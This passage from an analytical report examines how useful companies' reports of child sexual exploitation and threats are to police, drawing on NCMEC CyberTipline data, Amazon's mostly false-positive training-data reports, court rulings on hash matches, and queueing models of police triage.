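These percentages are rough because several German reports may make up one forwarded case, and Münch's 75% may refer only to the leads the BKA pursued. Even so, an official defending the system could cite 75% and a critic could cite 8% without misquoting the police.

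The BKA still receives more than 500 reports a day, and about half of them are not criminally relevant (Meister 2026, *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*). Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the German parliament, calls that half "false reports". Some surely are, but others may be accurate and still of no use to the police, because they describe images that German law permits or that American companies report out of caution.

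All five measures give the share of reports that proved useful. The share of cases that began with a report can be high even when that figure is low, so a source whose reports are mostly useless can still be the best one the police have. Irish police called fewer than one in ten of NCMEC's reports actionable, yet The Irish Times' *The US centre behind most of Ireland's online child sex abuse prosecutions* credits NCMEC, as its title indicates, with most of the country's prosecutions for these crimes.

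Patrick Breyer, a campaigner against the scanning of private messages, draws the opposite conclusion from the European figures. Companies generated 708,894 reports in 2024, and he considers them "noise" because the European Commission could not say how many convictions resulted. The lack of a total does show that the benefit is unproven, which is a serious objection to a system that scans private messages. But several countries failed to supply usable data on convictions, so it doesn't show that there were none.

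### Hard cases

Some reports are correct, but the police cannot act on them, for example because a man planning an attack has hidden his location. A report about him raises the company's precision but lowers the police's actionable rate. Better data might help the police find him, but changing the escalation threshold would not. Münch expects that if German internet providers had to store IP address records for three months, the share of leads that identify a suspect would rise from 75% to 95%, with no change in the reports themselves.

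A false report can also uncover another crime, as when officers visit a user about a joke and find stolen goods. The visit then counts as producing an arrest, though the threat was never real. It would be a mistake to credit such finds to the company's detector, because police who searched enough homes at random would also make arrests. A fair assessment would compare these finds with what the officers would have found by spending the same hours on other work.

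A weak report is harder to classify when it matters only in combination with what the police already know, such as their earlier contacts with the Tumbler Ridge killer. Whether such a report is actionable depends partly on who receives it. In terms of Bayes' theorem, the police may start with higher odds than the company. A marginal report from the worked example has odds of 4 to 1,800. If police records independently raised that user's odds of being dangerous 100-fold, they would become 400 to 1,800, a probability of 18%, and the same text would justify an urgent visit. But to find such cases, the police would have to check their records for every marginal report, including the 1,800 or so about harmless people, because the company cannot tell them in advance which ones to check.

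### Reports that nobody investigates

If an agency never investigates a report, nobody learns whether it was true, and this distorts every published rate. Suppose a police force receives 1,000 reports, investigates 200 and confirms 60. It can publish a rate of 6%, which treats all 800 uninvestigated reports as false, or 30%, which assumes they were as likely to be true as the 200 it investigated. The 30% figure is probably too high, because investigators tend to pick the most promising reports. The true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 86%, depending on how many of the 800 were true.

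Companies' own error rates have the same flaw. Meta told the European Commission that its error rate for child abuse material in the European Union was 0.12% in 2024, based on 1,800 reversed decisions out of 1.5 million items it acted on. This method counts a decision as correct unless a user appealed and won. Users appealed over about 76,900 items, and Meta reversed 2.3% of those decisions, roughly twenty times the published rate. People with good grounds are more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all items may be lower than 2.3%, but it is at least 0.12%.

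Google instead counts the flags that its human reviewers fail to confirm, which came to 10 out of 1,834 in 2024. Yubo, a social app, reported that its moderators took no action on 13% of the cases its software had flagged as grooming. Google's figure covers matches with known images, while Yubo's covers new images and conversations, which software has to interpret. Microsoft had too little data to calculate a rate. The European Commission warns that the companies used different methods, so these figures cannot be used to rank them.

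Courts face a related problem because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The true base rate may therefore be higher than the observed one, which Pollanen calls the strongest objection to the argument about courtroom tools. The reply is that the gap would have to be enormous to change the conclusion. Even if the base rate were 6% instead of 3%, a tool would need a likelihood ratio of about 16, well above what existing tools achieve. This reply is weaker for a police force that investigates only a small fraction of its reports and knows nothing about the rest.

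An investigation doesn't always show whether a threat was real either. When officers visit a user and find no weapon, he may have been joking, or he may have meant it and abandoned his plan when they arrived. The force will probably record a false report in both cases, even though the report prevented an attack in the second. For uninvestigated reports, the force could at least estimate the number of real threats by investigating a random sample of those it would otherwise set aside. If it investigated 50 of the 800 and confirmed one, its best estimate would be that the 800 included about 16 real threats, though the true number could be several times higher because the sample is so small.

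## What makes a report usable: evidence from the US child protection clearinghouse

Even a true report is of little use to the police if it doesn't help them find anyone. Companies decide what their reports contain, so they can often make them more useful without changing their detector or escalation threshold. The best evidence comes from the CyberTipline, NCMEC's reporting line for child sexual exploitation. In March 2026, NCMEC sent the US Senate an unusually frank account of the reports it receives from eight large companies, including Amazon's AI division and xAI.

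### The parts of a usable report

To find a suspect, police often start from an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. They ask the internet provider which customer was using that address at the time. When many customers share one address, the provider tells them apart by a second number, the port. A report that leaves out the port or the exact time may therefore lead police to many households instead of one.

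Police also need to know what the suspect did and how quickly to act. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises NCMEC's complaints, and its *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire* summarises the companies' replies. Companies fell short on every part of a good report.

| Question | Details that help answer it | Example from the Senate inquiry |
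|---|---|---|
| Who? | Name, email address, phone number, account identifier | xAI left out so much that over 90% of its reports were at first not actionable |
| Where? | IP address, port number, last known location | Only 4% of reports from Grindr, a dating app, had any location |
| When? | Exact times in a standard format | Meta promised to add standardised timestamps |
| What was seen? | The file, the surrounding chat, any prompt | Snapchat left substantive information out of reports about chats |
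| Did a person look at it? | A statement that an employee opened the file | Amazon sent 1.1 million reports before its staff had checked them |
| How urgent is it? | Signs of continuing abuse, blackmail or suicide risk | Meta failed 11 times to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts |

Some details matter more for prosecuting a suspect than for finding one. For instance, Snapchat has started to include evidence that the reported user knew the child's age.

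### What NCMEC's figures count

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies. It labelled more than 18.8 million reports "referral", meaning they contained enough information for the police, and more than 4.5 million "informational". These two counts add up to 23.3 million, two million more than the total, and NCMEC does not explain the difference.

One possible explanation is bundling, which lets a large platform combine many incidents from one viral event, such as a meme, into fewer reports. Souras, testifying to Congress for NCMEC, said a bundled report still contains information on every user and incident. If NCMEC labels those incidents separately, it would have more labels than reports, but it has not confirmed that it labels them this way.

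Bundling also makes it hard to compare years. Meta, the only company bundling reports at the time of Souras's testimony, began in March 2024, and the total fell from 36.2 million reports in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. The drop is not evidence that abuse declined. A change in the law can also increase the number of reports. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), online platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after the REPORT Act had made such reports compulsory.

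About four in five of the labels were "referral", but NCMEC assigns the label according to what a report contains, and police may still find the contents useless. Police judged over 80% of the Snapchat reports they gave feedback on to be not actionable. They closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because they lacked the information to open an investigation (The Washington Times (2026)). These figures may overstate the problem if officers are more likely to send feedback on bad reports than on good ones. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told the Senate that it was disappointed by NCMEC's description of its reporting (Meta (2026)).

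More than 10% of company reports lacked enough information for NCMEC to work out where the offence took place. (NCMEC also gives the share of all reports with an unknown origin as 14%, without reconciling the two figures.)

NCMEC escalated just over 53,000 reports in 2025, or one in 400, because they were urgent or a child was in imminent danger. That is about 145 a day. Coffren (2025), testifying for NCMEC, told the Senate that its systems had alerted staff to over 1,400 possibly urgent reports a day in 2024. If the systems raised as many alerts in 2025, at most about one in ten led to an escalation. NCMEC therefore has its own base rate problem, because its analysts must quickly find the few urgent reports among many alerts that don't lead to escalation.

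### Amazon's million reports

In 2025 Amazon was an extreme case of a company sending reports that nobody could use. Its separate CyberTipline account for material found in data for AI projects, Amazon AI Services, sent 30,759 reports in 2024 and 1,098,047 in 2025. The 2025 total was about 5% of all reports the CyberTipline received that year and nearly three quarters of the 1.5 million linked to generative AI. The reports concerned images and videos that Amazon had collected from the public web to train its models, so they were unrelated to anything users had asked a chatbot to do.

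Before training, Amazon compared the hashes of these files with those of known abuse images. Some kinds of hash also match near-copies, such as cropped or resized images, and the company running the scan chooses how close a match must be. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg, "We intentionally use an over-inclusive threshold for scanning." Bloomberg's investigation appeared in The Star as *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*. Amazon believed it had over-reported to avoid missing anything.

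The reports from Amazon identified no suspect or location and did not include the file or its hash. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that her team had made clear to Amazon that the reports were "inactionable". According to NCMEC, an Amazon representative said that the company had designed its systems not to collect or keep information about the content or the user. Amazon told Bloomberg that it lacked the necessary details because of how it sourced the data. That can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon later found web addresses for some of the files and gave them to NCMEC.

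In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, who led the inquiry, Amazon (2026) disclosed that when its staff finally reviewed the flagged files, they confirmed 4,376 as child sexual abuse material and judged the other 99.6% to be false positives. Amazon retracted 1,093,671 reports.

The precision of these reports was therefore 0.4%, even though the scan rarely flagged a harmless file. Amazon says it scanned "billions" of files. If that means at least two billion, the scan wrongly flagged at most one file in about 1,800. But the confirmed files made up at most one in 450,000, so false flags far outnumbered them even at that low rate.

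A lenient threshold makes sense for cleaning training data, since a company loses almost nothing by discarding a harmless picture. Amazon mistakenly used the same threshold to decide what to report. If its staff had reviewed the flagged files first, it would have sent about 12 reports a day instead of 3,000. Amazon has since introduced that review, and its reports now include the file and the web address where Amazon found it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

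These reports probably took up less police time than one might expect from their number, because they contained nothing to investigate. A smaller number of false reports with names and addresses could have taken up far more. The clearest damage was to public understanding of AI-generated abuse.

### The "Generative AI" checkbox

The CyberTipline form has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". NCMEC's technical instructions say it is for files believed to be AI-generated. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that companies also tick it for other reasons, such as when a user types a request for abuse images or uploads a known image as part of a prompt. Amazon ticked the box for files in its training data. Companies can use a free-text field to explain why they ticked the box, but they don't have to.

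In July 2025 The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The article ran under a headline that described AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as "flooding the internet". The press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that such material was proliferating. HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* also described the half-year figures as an alarming surge in AI-generated exploitation. In January 2026 Rep. Courtney used the reports to argue that the AI industry should bear more of the cost (Office of Rep. Courtney, *Courtney Presses for AI Industry Accountability Amid Avalanche of Child Exploitation Reports*, 2026).

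Two weeks later, Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, so at least 78% of the "flood" contained no AI-generated abuse images. Pfefferkorn had long suspected that the number was misleading, but she at first took Amazon's reports to be matches with real abuse images. She then learned that many were false positives, and Amazon's letter in April showed that nearly all were. It took the public nine months to learn that most of the reports behind the headline concerned harmless files.

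Pfefferkorn blames both organisations. Amazon could have explained its reports in a few sentences when it began sending them. NCMEC knew that the checkbox was ambiguous and published the total without saying what it included. NCMEC replied that it was modernising its reporting system over several years, that a better form would still depend on what companies chose to enter, and that it had learned of the false positives only the week before. The last point reflects badly on Amazon, but also raises the question of how hard NCMEC had pressed a company whose reports had risen 25-fold.

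A fuller breakdown is now available in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

| What the AI-related reports of 2025 concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | About 1.1 million |
| Abuse material that companies identified in training data, apart from Amazon's reports | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | Over 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate such material | Over 30,000 |
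| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file through AI, without a text prompt | Over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what it was | Over 133,000 |

Leaving out Amazon, the categories add up to about 330,000, some 70,000 short of what the 1.5 million total implies. NCMEC also says more than 182,000 reports involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made abuse material. It can reach that number only by including the 145,000 reports without a text prompt. Many of those users may have committed a serious crime just by possessing the file, but an upload without instructions is weak evidence that they were trying to generate a new image.

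The checkbox also misses a great deal of AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, whereas companies had marked only about 11,000. (Amazon's reports presumably don't affect this comparison, since they came without files.)

AI-generated abuse seems to be growing, even if the first headlines were wrong about its scale. NCMEC made 14 reports of it available to Georgia's state investigators in 2023, 202 in 2025, and 448 in the first three months of 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Ossoff's *Sen. Ossoff Investigating the Risks to Children from AI*. Part of the latest jump may be due to better reporting, because NCMEC can direct a report to Georgia only if it contains a location. The basic definition was still unclear to at least one senator in June 2026, when his office asked NCMEC what a "generative AI nexus"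 meant (Office of Sen. Ossoff, 2026).

### AI companies that left out the location

NCMEC has named 12 companies that each sent at least 100 reports in 2025 and, in more than half of them, did not include the information needed to determine where the offence occurred. Four were AI companies or divisions: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, xAI and Invoke AI, which makes image-generation software. None of Invoke AI's 2,838 reports had a usable location.

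xAI's problem was easier to fix than Amazon's. The company sent over 135,000 reports in 2025, and NCMEC's main complaint was that they contained too little about the user. NCMEC says it met xAI's staff and then had to take the matter to X Corp., a related company, before xAI resent its past reports with more detail. Fernández (2026), xAI's head of government affairs for the Americas, says the company acted promptly on NCMEC's feedback. By 10 January 2026, it had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users. By both accounts, xAI could supply the missing details once it decided to.

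xAI says that all its reports since the start of 2026 include the fuller set of data, with names, email addresses and phone numbers where it has them, as well as IP addresses. It has also begun to include the prompts that users typed to generate images. Meanwhile its volume has roughly tripled, from about 370 reports a day in 2025 to over 1,100 a day by late April 2026. Police may now be able to act on a larger share of xAI's reports, but they also have many more to assess.

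NCMEC saw significant improvements at Amazon AI Services, xAI and Grindr in the early months of 2026, and by August it was praising all eight companies in the Senate inquiry. It has not yet published new percentages to support this. Character Technologies and Invoke AI were not part of the inquiry, and NCMEC mentioned no improvement by either.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear on NCMEC's list, which suggests that at least half of their reports could be placed. Their absence does not show whether police found the reports useful. By OpenAI's count, its reports rose by 69% in a year, from 75,027 in the first half of 2025 to 126,597 in the first half of 2026. These counts can exceed the number of suspects because OpenAI may send several reports about one user or image, and it counts each supplement to an earlier report as another report.

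Anthropic's numbers are smaller and harder to compare. Anthropic says it reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. For the first half of 2026, it switched to counting reports and made 15,079. Of these, 12,614 came from matches with known images and 2,018 from software that recognises new abuse images. Only 193 were in the remaining category, which covers grooming, enticement, trafficking and imminent risk to a child. (Anthropic doesn't explain the other 254.) Uploaded images, which are much easier to check than conversations, therefore account for nearly all of Anthropic's reports to NCMEC.

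### Files that nobody at the company has opened

A company can also save police the work of getting a warrant by having an employee open the file before reporting it. Police may repeat a company's search without a warrant but may not go beyond it, and American appeals courts disagree about whether a hash match by software is enough to let police open the file without one.

The argument against requiring a warrant is that a hash match already reveals what is in the file. Somebody at the company has looked at the same image, or a very similar one, so an officer who opens the new copy learns almost nothing more. The Eleventh Circuit (July 2026) held that a hash match by Google was itself a private search that allowed investigators to open the file.

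The Second Circuit had rejected that reasoning in 2024, in *United States v. Maher*. A Google employee had seen someone else's copy of the image, but nobody at Google had looked at Maher's copy, in which he had a privacy interest. The judges held that a match might well justify a warrant but did not remove the need for one. In March 2026 the Fourth Circuit also required a warrant, and compared files in a cloud account to papers in a filing cabinet.

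The Fourth Circuit sided with the Second and Ninth Circuits against the Fifth and Sixth, according to Hoodline's *Cloud Privacy Win, Prison Term Sticks in North Carolina Google Drive Bust* (2026). The Eleventh Circuit's decision makes the split three against three. The D.C. Circuit (2026) avoided the question because a magistrate judge had later authorised the government to open the files in its case.

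Amazon's matches are relevant to this dispute because the case for opening a file without a warrant depends on a match being almost as reliable as looking at the file, and 99.6% of Amazon's matches were wrong. Amazon's threshold was unusually lenient, so its error rate can't be applied to Google's matches. But a court that relies on a match ought to know how close a match the company required. Google sometimes has a reviewer open the matched file before reporting it and sometimes doesn't, according to the text of the Fourth Circuit's ruling on FindLaw.

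A conviction can stand even when police fail to get a required warrant. Lexipol notes in its advice to officers that the Fourth Circuit found a violation but upheld the conviction. Courts often accept evidence if the police acted in good faith. However, a federal court in Wisconsin refused in 2025 to apply this good-faith exception to investigators who had opened an unviewed file, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025).

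A study of 33,000 warrant applications in Utah found that judges took a median of three minutes to review an application and approved 93% on first submission, according to Independent Women's *What Google Finds the Government Sees* (2026). Most of the work of getting a warrant must therefore fall on the officer who writes the application.

Human review matters even more for newly generated images. Their hashes are not on any list, so software has to judge what they show, and possibly no person has seen them before. An officer who opens such a file may well learn something new, so the argument for opening it without a warrant is weak even in the more lenient circuits. The same seems to apply to a chat that only software has read, though these rulings concerned files.

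### How many reports are relevant to European police

Many CyberTipline reports go to Europe, where police check them against their own countries' laws. Staff at Germany's BKA first decide whether a report describes an offence under German law, then look for a lead that could support an investigation and work out which police force should handle it. The BKA says it received 55,635 reports from NCMEC in 2020, and by 2024 the number had nearly quadrupled.

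The share of relevant reports rose slightly as the volume grew, at least in the last of those years. The German government told the Bundestag that 89,336 reports were criminally relevant in 2023, or 49.6% of the total. In 2024 the share was 51.7%. Relevant reports rose by about 17,000, equal to about two thirds of the increase of about 25,000 in all reports.

This looks much better than the worked example in which a company lowers its threshold and adds almost only false reports. But lower thresholds may not have caused the German increase. Companies may have had more users or found more known images. Meta also began bundling viral memes in March 2024, which may have removed many irrelevant reports from the count.

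Germany's share of about half is also well above the 20% to 30% of reports that described a plausible offence in Ireland in 2020. Part of that gap may reflect differences in law and in how the two police forces classify reports. Stopline, an Austrian hotline run by the internet industry, takes tips from the public and has found illegal material in about 25% of the reports it has handled since 1998, according to its *Jahresbericht 2025*. It covers neo-Nazi content as well as child abuse. The comparison is too loose to prove that companies report more accurately than the public, but it doesn't suggest that they report less accurately.

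European figures for 2026 will be hard to interpret. The EU rule that allowed platforms to voluntarily scan for child abuse material expired on 3 April, and on 23 July the Council of the EU announced that the rule would be reinstated until April 2028, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. When a similar gap opened in December 2020, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58%. If German police receive fewer reports for 2026, the most likely explanation will be that companies scanned less.

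## What happens when reports outrun investigators

A detailed and accurate report is no use until someone reads it, and it can wait a long time, depending on the agency's triage capacity. Delays become serious even before incoming reports reach that capacity. Once they exceed it, the agency has to leave some reports unread, and its results depend on how well it chooses which ones to read.

### Why delays grow before the limit

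The number of reports varies from day to day, and so does the time each one takes. A queue builds up on busy days, and the agency can clear it only with the capacity left over on quiet ones. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a formula for this. Let *a* be the average number of reports that arrive in a day and *m* the number the agency can assess in a day. Suppose that reports arrive at random, that the time needed for each varies randomly (many short, a few long), and that officers take them in order of arrival. Then, as long as *a* is smaller than *m*:

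mean wait in days = *a* / (*m*(*m* − *a*))

The wait is the time before anyone starts on a report. The waits below are for an agency that can assess 100 reports a day.

| Reports arriving per day | Spare capacity per day | Mean wait in days | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0.04 | 3 |
| 95 | 5 | 0.19 | 18 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.99 | 98 |
| More than 100 | None | Grows without end | Grows without end |

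Going from 80 to 95 reports a day adds 19% to the workload but makes the wait nearly five times as long. Another four reports a day make it about five times as long again. The wait grows this quickly because the spare capacity, *m* − *a*, is in the denominator. After a bad day leaves a backlog of 20 reports, an agency with room for 20 more a day clears it in about a day, while an agency with room for one more needs about 20 days and will probably have another bad day before then. Reports at the first agency wait only about 20 minutes of an eight-hour day because its officers are idle a fifth of the time, though an accountant might call that overstaffing.

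Above 100 reports a day, the backlog grows by *a* − *m* reports every day, and a report that arrives *t* days after the overload began waits about *t*(*a* − *m*)/*m* days. The wait reaches 90 days after 900 days at 110 reports a day, and after 90 days at 200 a day. American platforms used to have to preserve a report's contents for only 90 days. The REPORT Act extended that to a year, which gives the agency with 200 reports a day about nine more months before its evidence starts to expire, but doesn't shorten the queue.

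In some ways, the formula underestimates the wait. It assumes that the time per report varies moderately, but an officer can close a report about a meme in minutes and may need hours for one that requires a warrant. If the standard deviation of the time per report is three times the mean, instead of equal to it, the wait is five times as long. Reports also arrive in batches, as when xAI resubmitted its reports on 28,255 users. Police capacity can also fall, because officers leave and those who stay may give each report less attention after many false alarms.

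In other ways the formula is too pessimistic. Officers can ignore reports that NCMEC has labelled "informational", and they don't have to take the rest in order of arrival. Suppose five of the 99 reports a day are urgent, and officers can recognise them on sight and take them first. The urgent reports then wait about five minutes on average, while the mean wait for the others rises only from 0.99 days to 1.04. With 200 reports a day, the five urgent ones would still wait about five minutes. An overloaded agency can therefore respond quickly to urgent reports if it can identify them.

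### An agency that can investigate 500 reports

The same condition determines whether a lower escalation threshold helps or hurts. In the earlier example, a company with a strict detector sent the police 272 reports, 72 of them true. With a loose detector, it sent about 2,076, of which 76 were true. Suppose the police can investigate 500 reports, and an investigation always reveals whether a threat is real.

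Under the strict setting, the police investigate all 272 reports and find all 72 real cases. Under the loose setting, they cannot investigate more than 1,500 of the reports. If they choose 500 at random, they can expect to find 500 × 76 / 2,076, or about 18 real cases. They find 54 fewer dangerous people than under the strict setting, even though the company has reported four more. To find 72 by random choice, they would need to investigate nearly 2,000 reports, about four times their capacity.

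If the police could rank the reports perfectly, they would find all 76, and the loose setting would be slightly better than the strict one. Real agencies fall somewhere in between, so which setting is better depends on how well they first sort the reports.

| How the police choose among the 2,076 reports | Real cases found |
|---|---|
| At random | 18 |
| Discard half of the false reports and no true ones, then choose at random | 35 |
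| Discard 80% of the false reports and 25% of the true ones | 57 |
| Discard 80% of the false reports and 5% of the true ones | 72 |
| Rank perfectly | 76 |

Just to match the strict setting, officers would have to recognise four fifths of the false reports while wrongly dismissing only one true report in twenty. That would be hard, because the company's software and staff have already removed the cases they thought were clearly harmless.

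The company could prevent most of the loss by marking which reports would also have passed its strict threshold. The police would investigate those 272 first and spend their remaining 228 investigations on the others, finding between 72 and 73 real cases in total. Lowering the threshold would then barely change how many real cases the police find. The large drop to 18 happens because the company mixes strong and weak reports without saying which are which.

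### Why officers struggled to rank CyberTipline reports

In 2024 American police had far more reports of child sexual exploitation than they could investigate, but Grossman and colleagues concluded from 66 interviews and a three-day visit to NCMEC's headquarters that volume was not the core of the problem. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a summary of the study, describes two reports that each concern a person who uploaded a single abuse image. Investigating one would lead nowhere and investigating the other would reveal that the uploader is abusing a child, but an officer could not tell from the reports which to choose.

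Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah (2024), in *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, imagine a detective who arrives at work to find eight new reports. The first two look alike and concern decades-old images of children who are now adults. The third contains a horrific new video, and the detective spends half an hour on it before noticing that the uploader, "bobthecat4", is the same person as "bobthecat3", whose case has already gone to a local force. The next three concern the same well-known meme and take 15 minutes to close. The seventh is a file that nobody at the platform has opened, and the detective gets a warrant only to find the same meme. In the eighth, a blackmailer is threatening to send a child's nude picture to the child's friends. The child needs help at once, but the blackmailer is almost certainly in West Africa, largely out of the detective's reach.

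Five of the eight reports gave the detective nothing new to pursue. The timings are illustrative, but even worthless reports take time to dismiss. If an officer spent five minutes on each of the 1,804 marginal reports in the worked example, as the detective did on each of the three memes, the review would take 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, and would find at most four more real cases.

The study traced the difficulty partly to the platforms. Some executives were unwilling to assign engineers to fill in the reporting form properly, and safety staff changed jobs often and left little documentation. Small platforms, which report rarely, often didn't know what police needed, but platforms that sent many reports didn't always send good ones either.

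NCMEC could not match the salaries that technology companies offer engineers, and the companies' safety teams often hired its staff away. It had begun to link reports that shared an identifier, such as an email address, but not for every type of identifier. Officers might not see the links it did find, because police forces use many different case management programs and some don't display them.

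The law also discouraged the obvious remedy of telling platforms what to send. Because NCMEC counts as a government body or agent, a court might treat a platform that followed NCMEC's instructions as a government agent too and exclude the evidence the platform found. NCMEC was therefore reluctant to put best practices in writing, and newcomers had to learn from established platforms or industry groups.

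Interviews are good evidence of why officers found reports hard to rank, but weaker evidence of how often officers ranked them wrongly. Measuring that would require comparing the reports officers set aside with those they pursued.

### What software could add

An AI model that reads only the two lookalike reports can't rank them any better than an officer can, because the reports don't contain the information that separates them. Any improvement has to come from information outside the report. Grossman and colleagues suggest that NCMEC check whether an uploader's IP address is already known for sharing abuse images on peer-to-peer networks, where users exchange files directly. They also suggest linking blackmail cases by their wording, since the gangs behind them discard email addresses and phone numbers after one use but reuse whole sentences.

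Neither check needs a very advanced model, but the second needs the chat in a form that software can read. In 2024 the CyberTipline form had no structured field for chats, so some platforms attached them as files. This made automatic translation harder, which is a serious drawback because most reports go abroad.

Legal restrictions on NCMEC's use of cloud services (computing rented from outside companies) made it harder to use machine learning, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory. The people interviewed disagreed about whether such sensitive material should be in the cloud at all.

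Reports of violent threats are somewhat different because a long conversation contains many more clues than a single uploaded image. A language model might detect a change of tone or a detail about a weapon that a tired officer would miss. But the company's software and reviewers have already used the same text to decide to report the case, so a second model would help only to the extent that its mistakes differed from theirs.

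Police records are more promising because the company has not seen them. Suppose that half of the 76 dangerous people in the loose setting have a record of violence, against 5% of the 2,000 harmless ones. A program that matched names against police files would pick out 138 people, 38 of them dangerous. If the police investigated those first and chose the other 362 at random, they would find about 45 dangerous people. Checking for a record is crude, but it would more than double the 18 they would find by choosing everyone at random. They would still find far fewer than the 72 they would find under the strict setting. A first-time attacker with no record would also be less likely to be investigated than if the police chose everyone at random.

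A police force could test such a tool on old cases by hiding the outcomes, letting the software rank the reports, and counting how many of the real cases landed in the top 500. But software trained on the cases police investigated may learn which reports officers like to pursue, and could score well by copying their habits, including their blind spots. Investigating a random sample of the other reports would help here too.

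A test of a triage tool should contain the same proportion of real cases as the reports police receive. Even a tool that raises many false alerts can save a lot of work. NCMEC's systems save work by narrowing each day's reports to about 1,400 that may be urgent, but someone still has to read those.

### What has changed since the study

Some of the obstacles the study described have since become smaller. One hundred days after the study appeared, *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) listed the recommendations that others had already carried out in full or in part. Pfefferkorn did not claim credit for the study, since most of the changes were under way before it appeared.

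The REPORT Act required platforms to preserve reported material for a year and allowed them to keep it longer to combat child exploitation. It also addressed some of the liability fears that had made cloud companies unwilling to work with NCMEC. That removed part of the obstacle to better software, but NCMEC still needed engineers to build it.

In July 2024 the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child abuse, published a free collection of guidance for all technology companies, including an expert guide to reporting to the CyberTipline. Membership of the alliance cost at least $10,000, a lot for a small platform that might send only a few reports a year. The guide also avoided NCMEC's legal difficulty, since a private group can explain what makes a report useful with much less risk of turning a platform into a government agent.

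An increase in funding was less certain. A Senate committee proposed $107 million for the federal grant programme for missing and exploited children, a rise of $4 million, or about 4%, while the House version of the budget left funding unchanged. Even the Senate committee's increase would do little to help match the salaries technology companies pay.

Pfefferkorn also wrote that platforms still had to commit engineers and staff to better reports, and that NCMEC needed a prominent web page to help new platforms start reporting. Several large companies have since improved their reports under pressure from the Senate.

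She also wanted police to let outside researchers study what happens to reports after they arrive: how many the police investigate, how many lead to prosecutions, and where the delays occur. Of everything on her list, that research would do the most to show whether any of this has worked. Without such figures, the public debate has relied on what individual officers say.

### The testimony in New Mexico

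New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta over child safety came to trial in early 2026. On 12 February, Sergeant Benjamin Zwiebel, of the Internet Crimes Against Children unit in the state's Department of Justice, testified that Meta was unhelpful in addressing cybercrimes, according to *Meta not helpful on cybercrimes, New Mexico justice official says* (Hughes, 2026). *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that state officials described many of the company's tips as "trash".

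Officers made similar complaints to the Guardian. They said the number of tips had doubled, some described nothing criminal, and others lacked the evidence police needed to pursue them. They suspected the REPORT Act was partly to blame, since it had widened the duty to report and raised the fines for failing to do so.

The effect of a doubling in reports depends on how much spare capacity a police unit had. A unit that can assess 100 reports a day hardly notices a rise from 40 to 80, because the mean wait is still under 20 minutes. If the same unit goes from 80 to 160, it falls behind by 60 reports a day and has about 6,000 waiting after 100 days. Officers in two states could therefore give very different but accurate accounts of the same doubling.

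Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, replied in testimony on 19 March that the company at times over-reported and sent tips that might be useless because of federal law. This is a fair answer to some of the complaints, since the duty to report covers even old memes that no detective will pursue, and a company that fears a fine has reason to report doubtful cases as well.

The law doesn't explain the missing evidence, however, since Meta was free to send fuller reports. Nor does the law stop a company from ticking the box on the CyberTipline form that marks a file as a potential meme, which leads NCMEC to label the report "informational". Grossman and colleagues found that many reports of memes arrived with the box unticked, sometimes because a small change to the image had defeated the recognition software and sometimes because the platform had not invested in the engineering.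 (They did not say which platforms these were.)

The officers' statements are good evidence that useless tips reached them and took up their time. They were describing work they do every day, and those who testified did so under oath, in a trial where Meta's lawyers could challenge them. But Zwiebel works for the department that brought the lawsuit, just as Sinha works for the company it sued. Officers may also remember an infuriating tip better than a routine useful one, so "many" could mean a fifth of the tips or nine tenths.

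Testimony is even weaker evidence about causes. An officer can see that more tips are arriving but not why companies sent them. The suspicion about the REPORT Act is plausible because trafficking reports jumped after the Act made them compulsory. But companies may also have changed their detection software in the same period, and a rise in trafficking reports doesn't explain a rise in other kinds. To separate these causes, researchers would need monthly report counts by company and type of offence, and a record of what police did with each report.

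Showing that the useless tips delayed the rescue of a particular child would be harder still. Someone would have to find a true report that waited in the queue and work out when police would have reached it without the useless ones. Such delays may well have happened, since any unit near its limit makes true reports wait, but officers' general impressions aren't enough to establish how often.

### The queue inside the company

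A flagged conversation can also wait before it reaches the police, because the company's own reviewers have limited capacity. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said that "a small team" reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that faces millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

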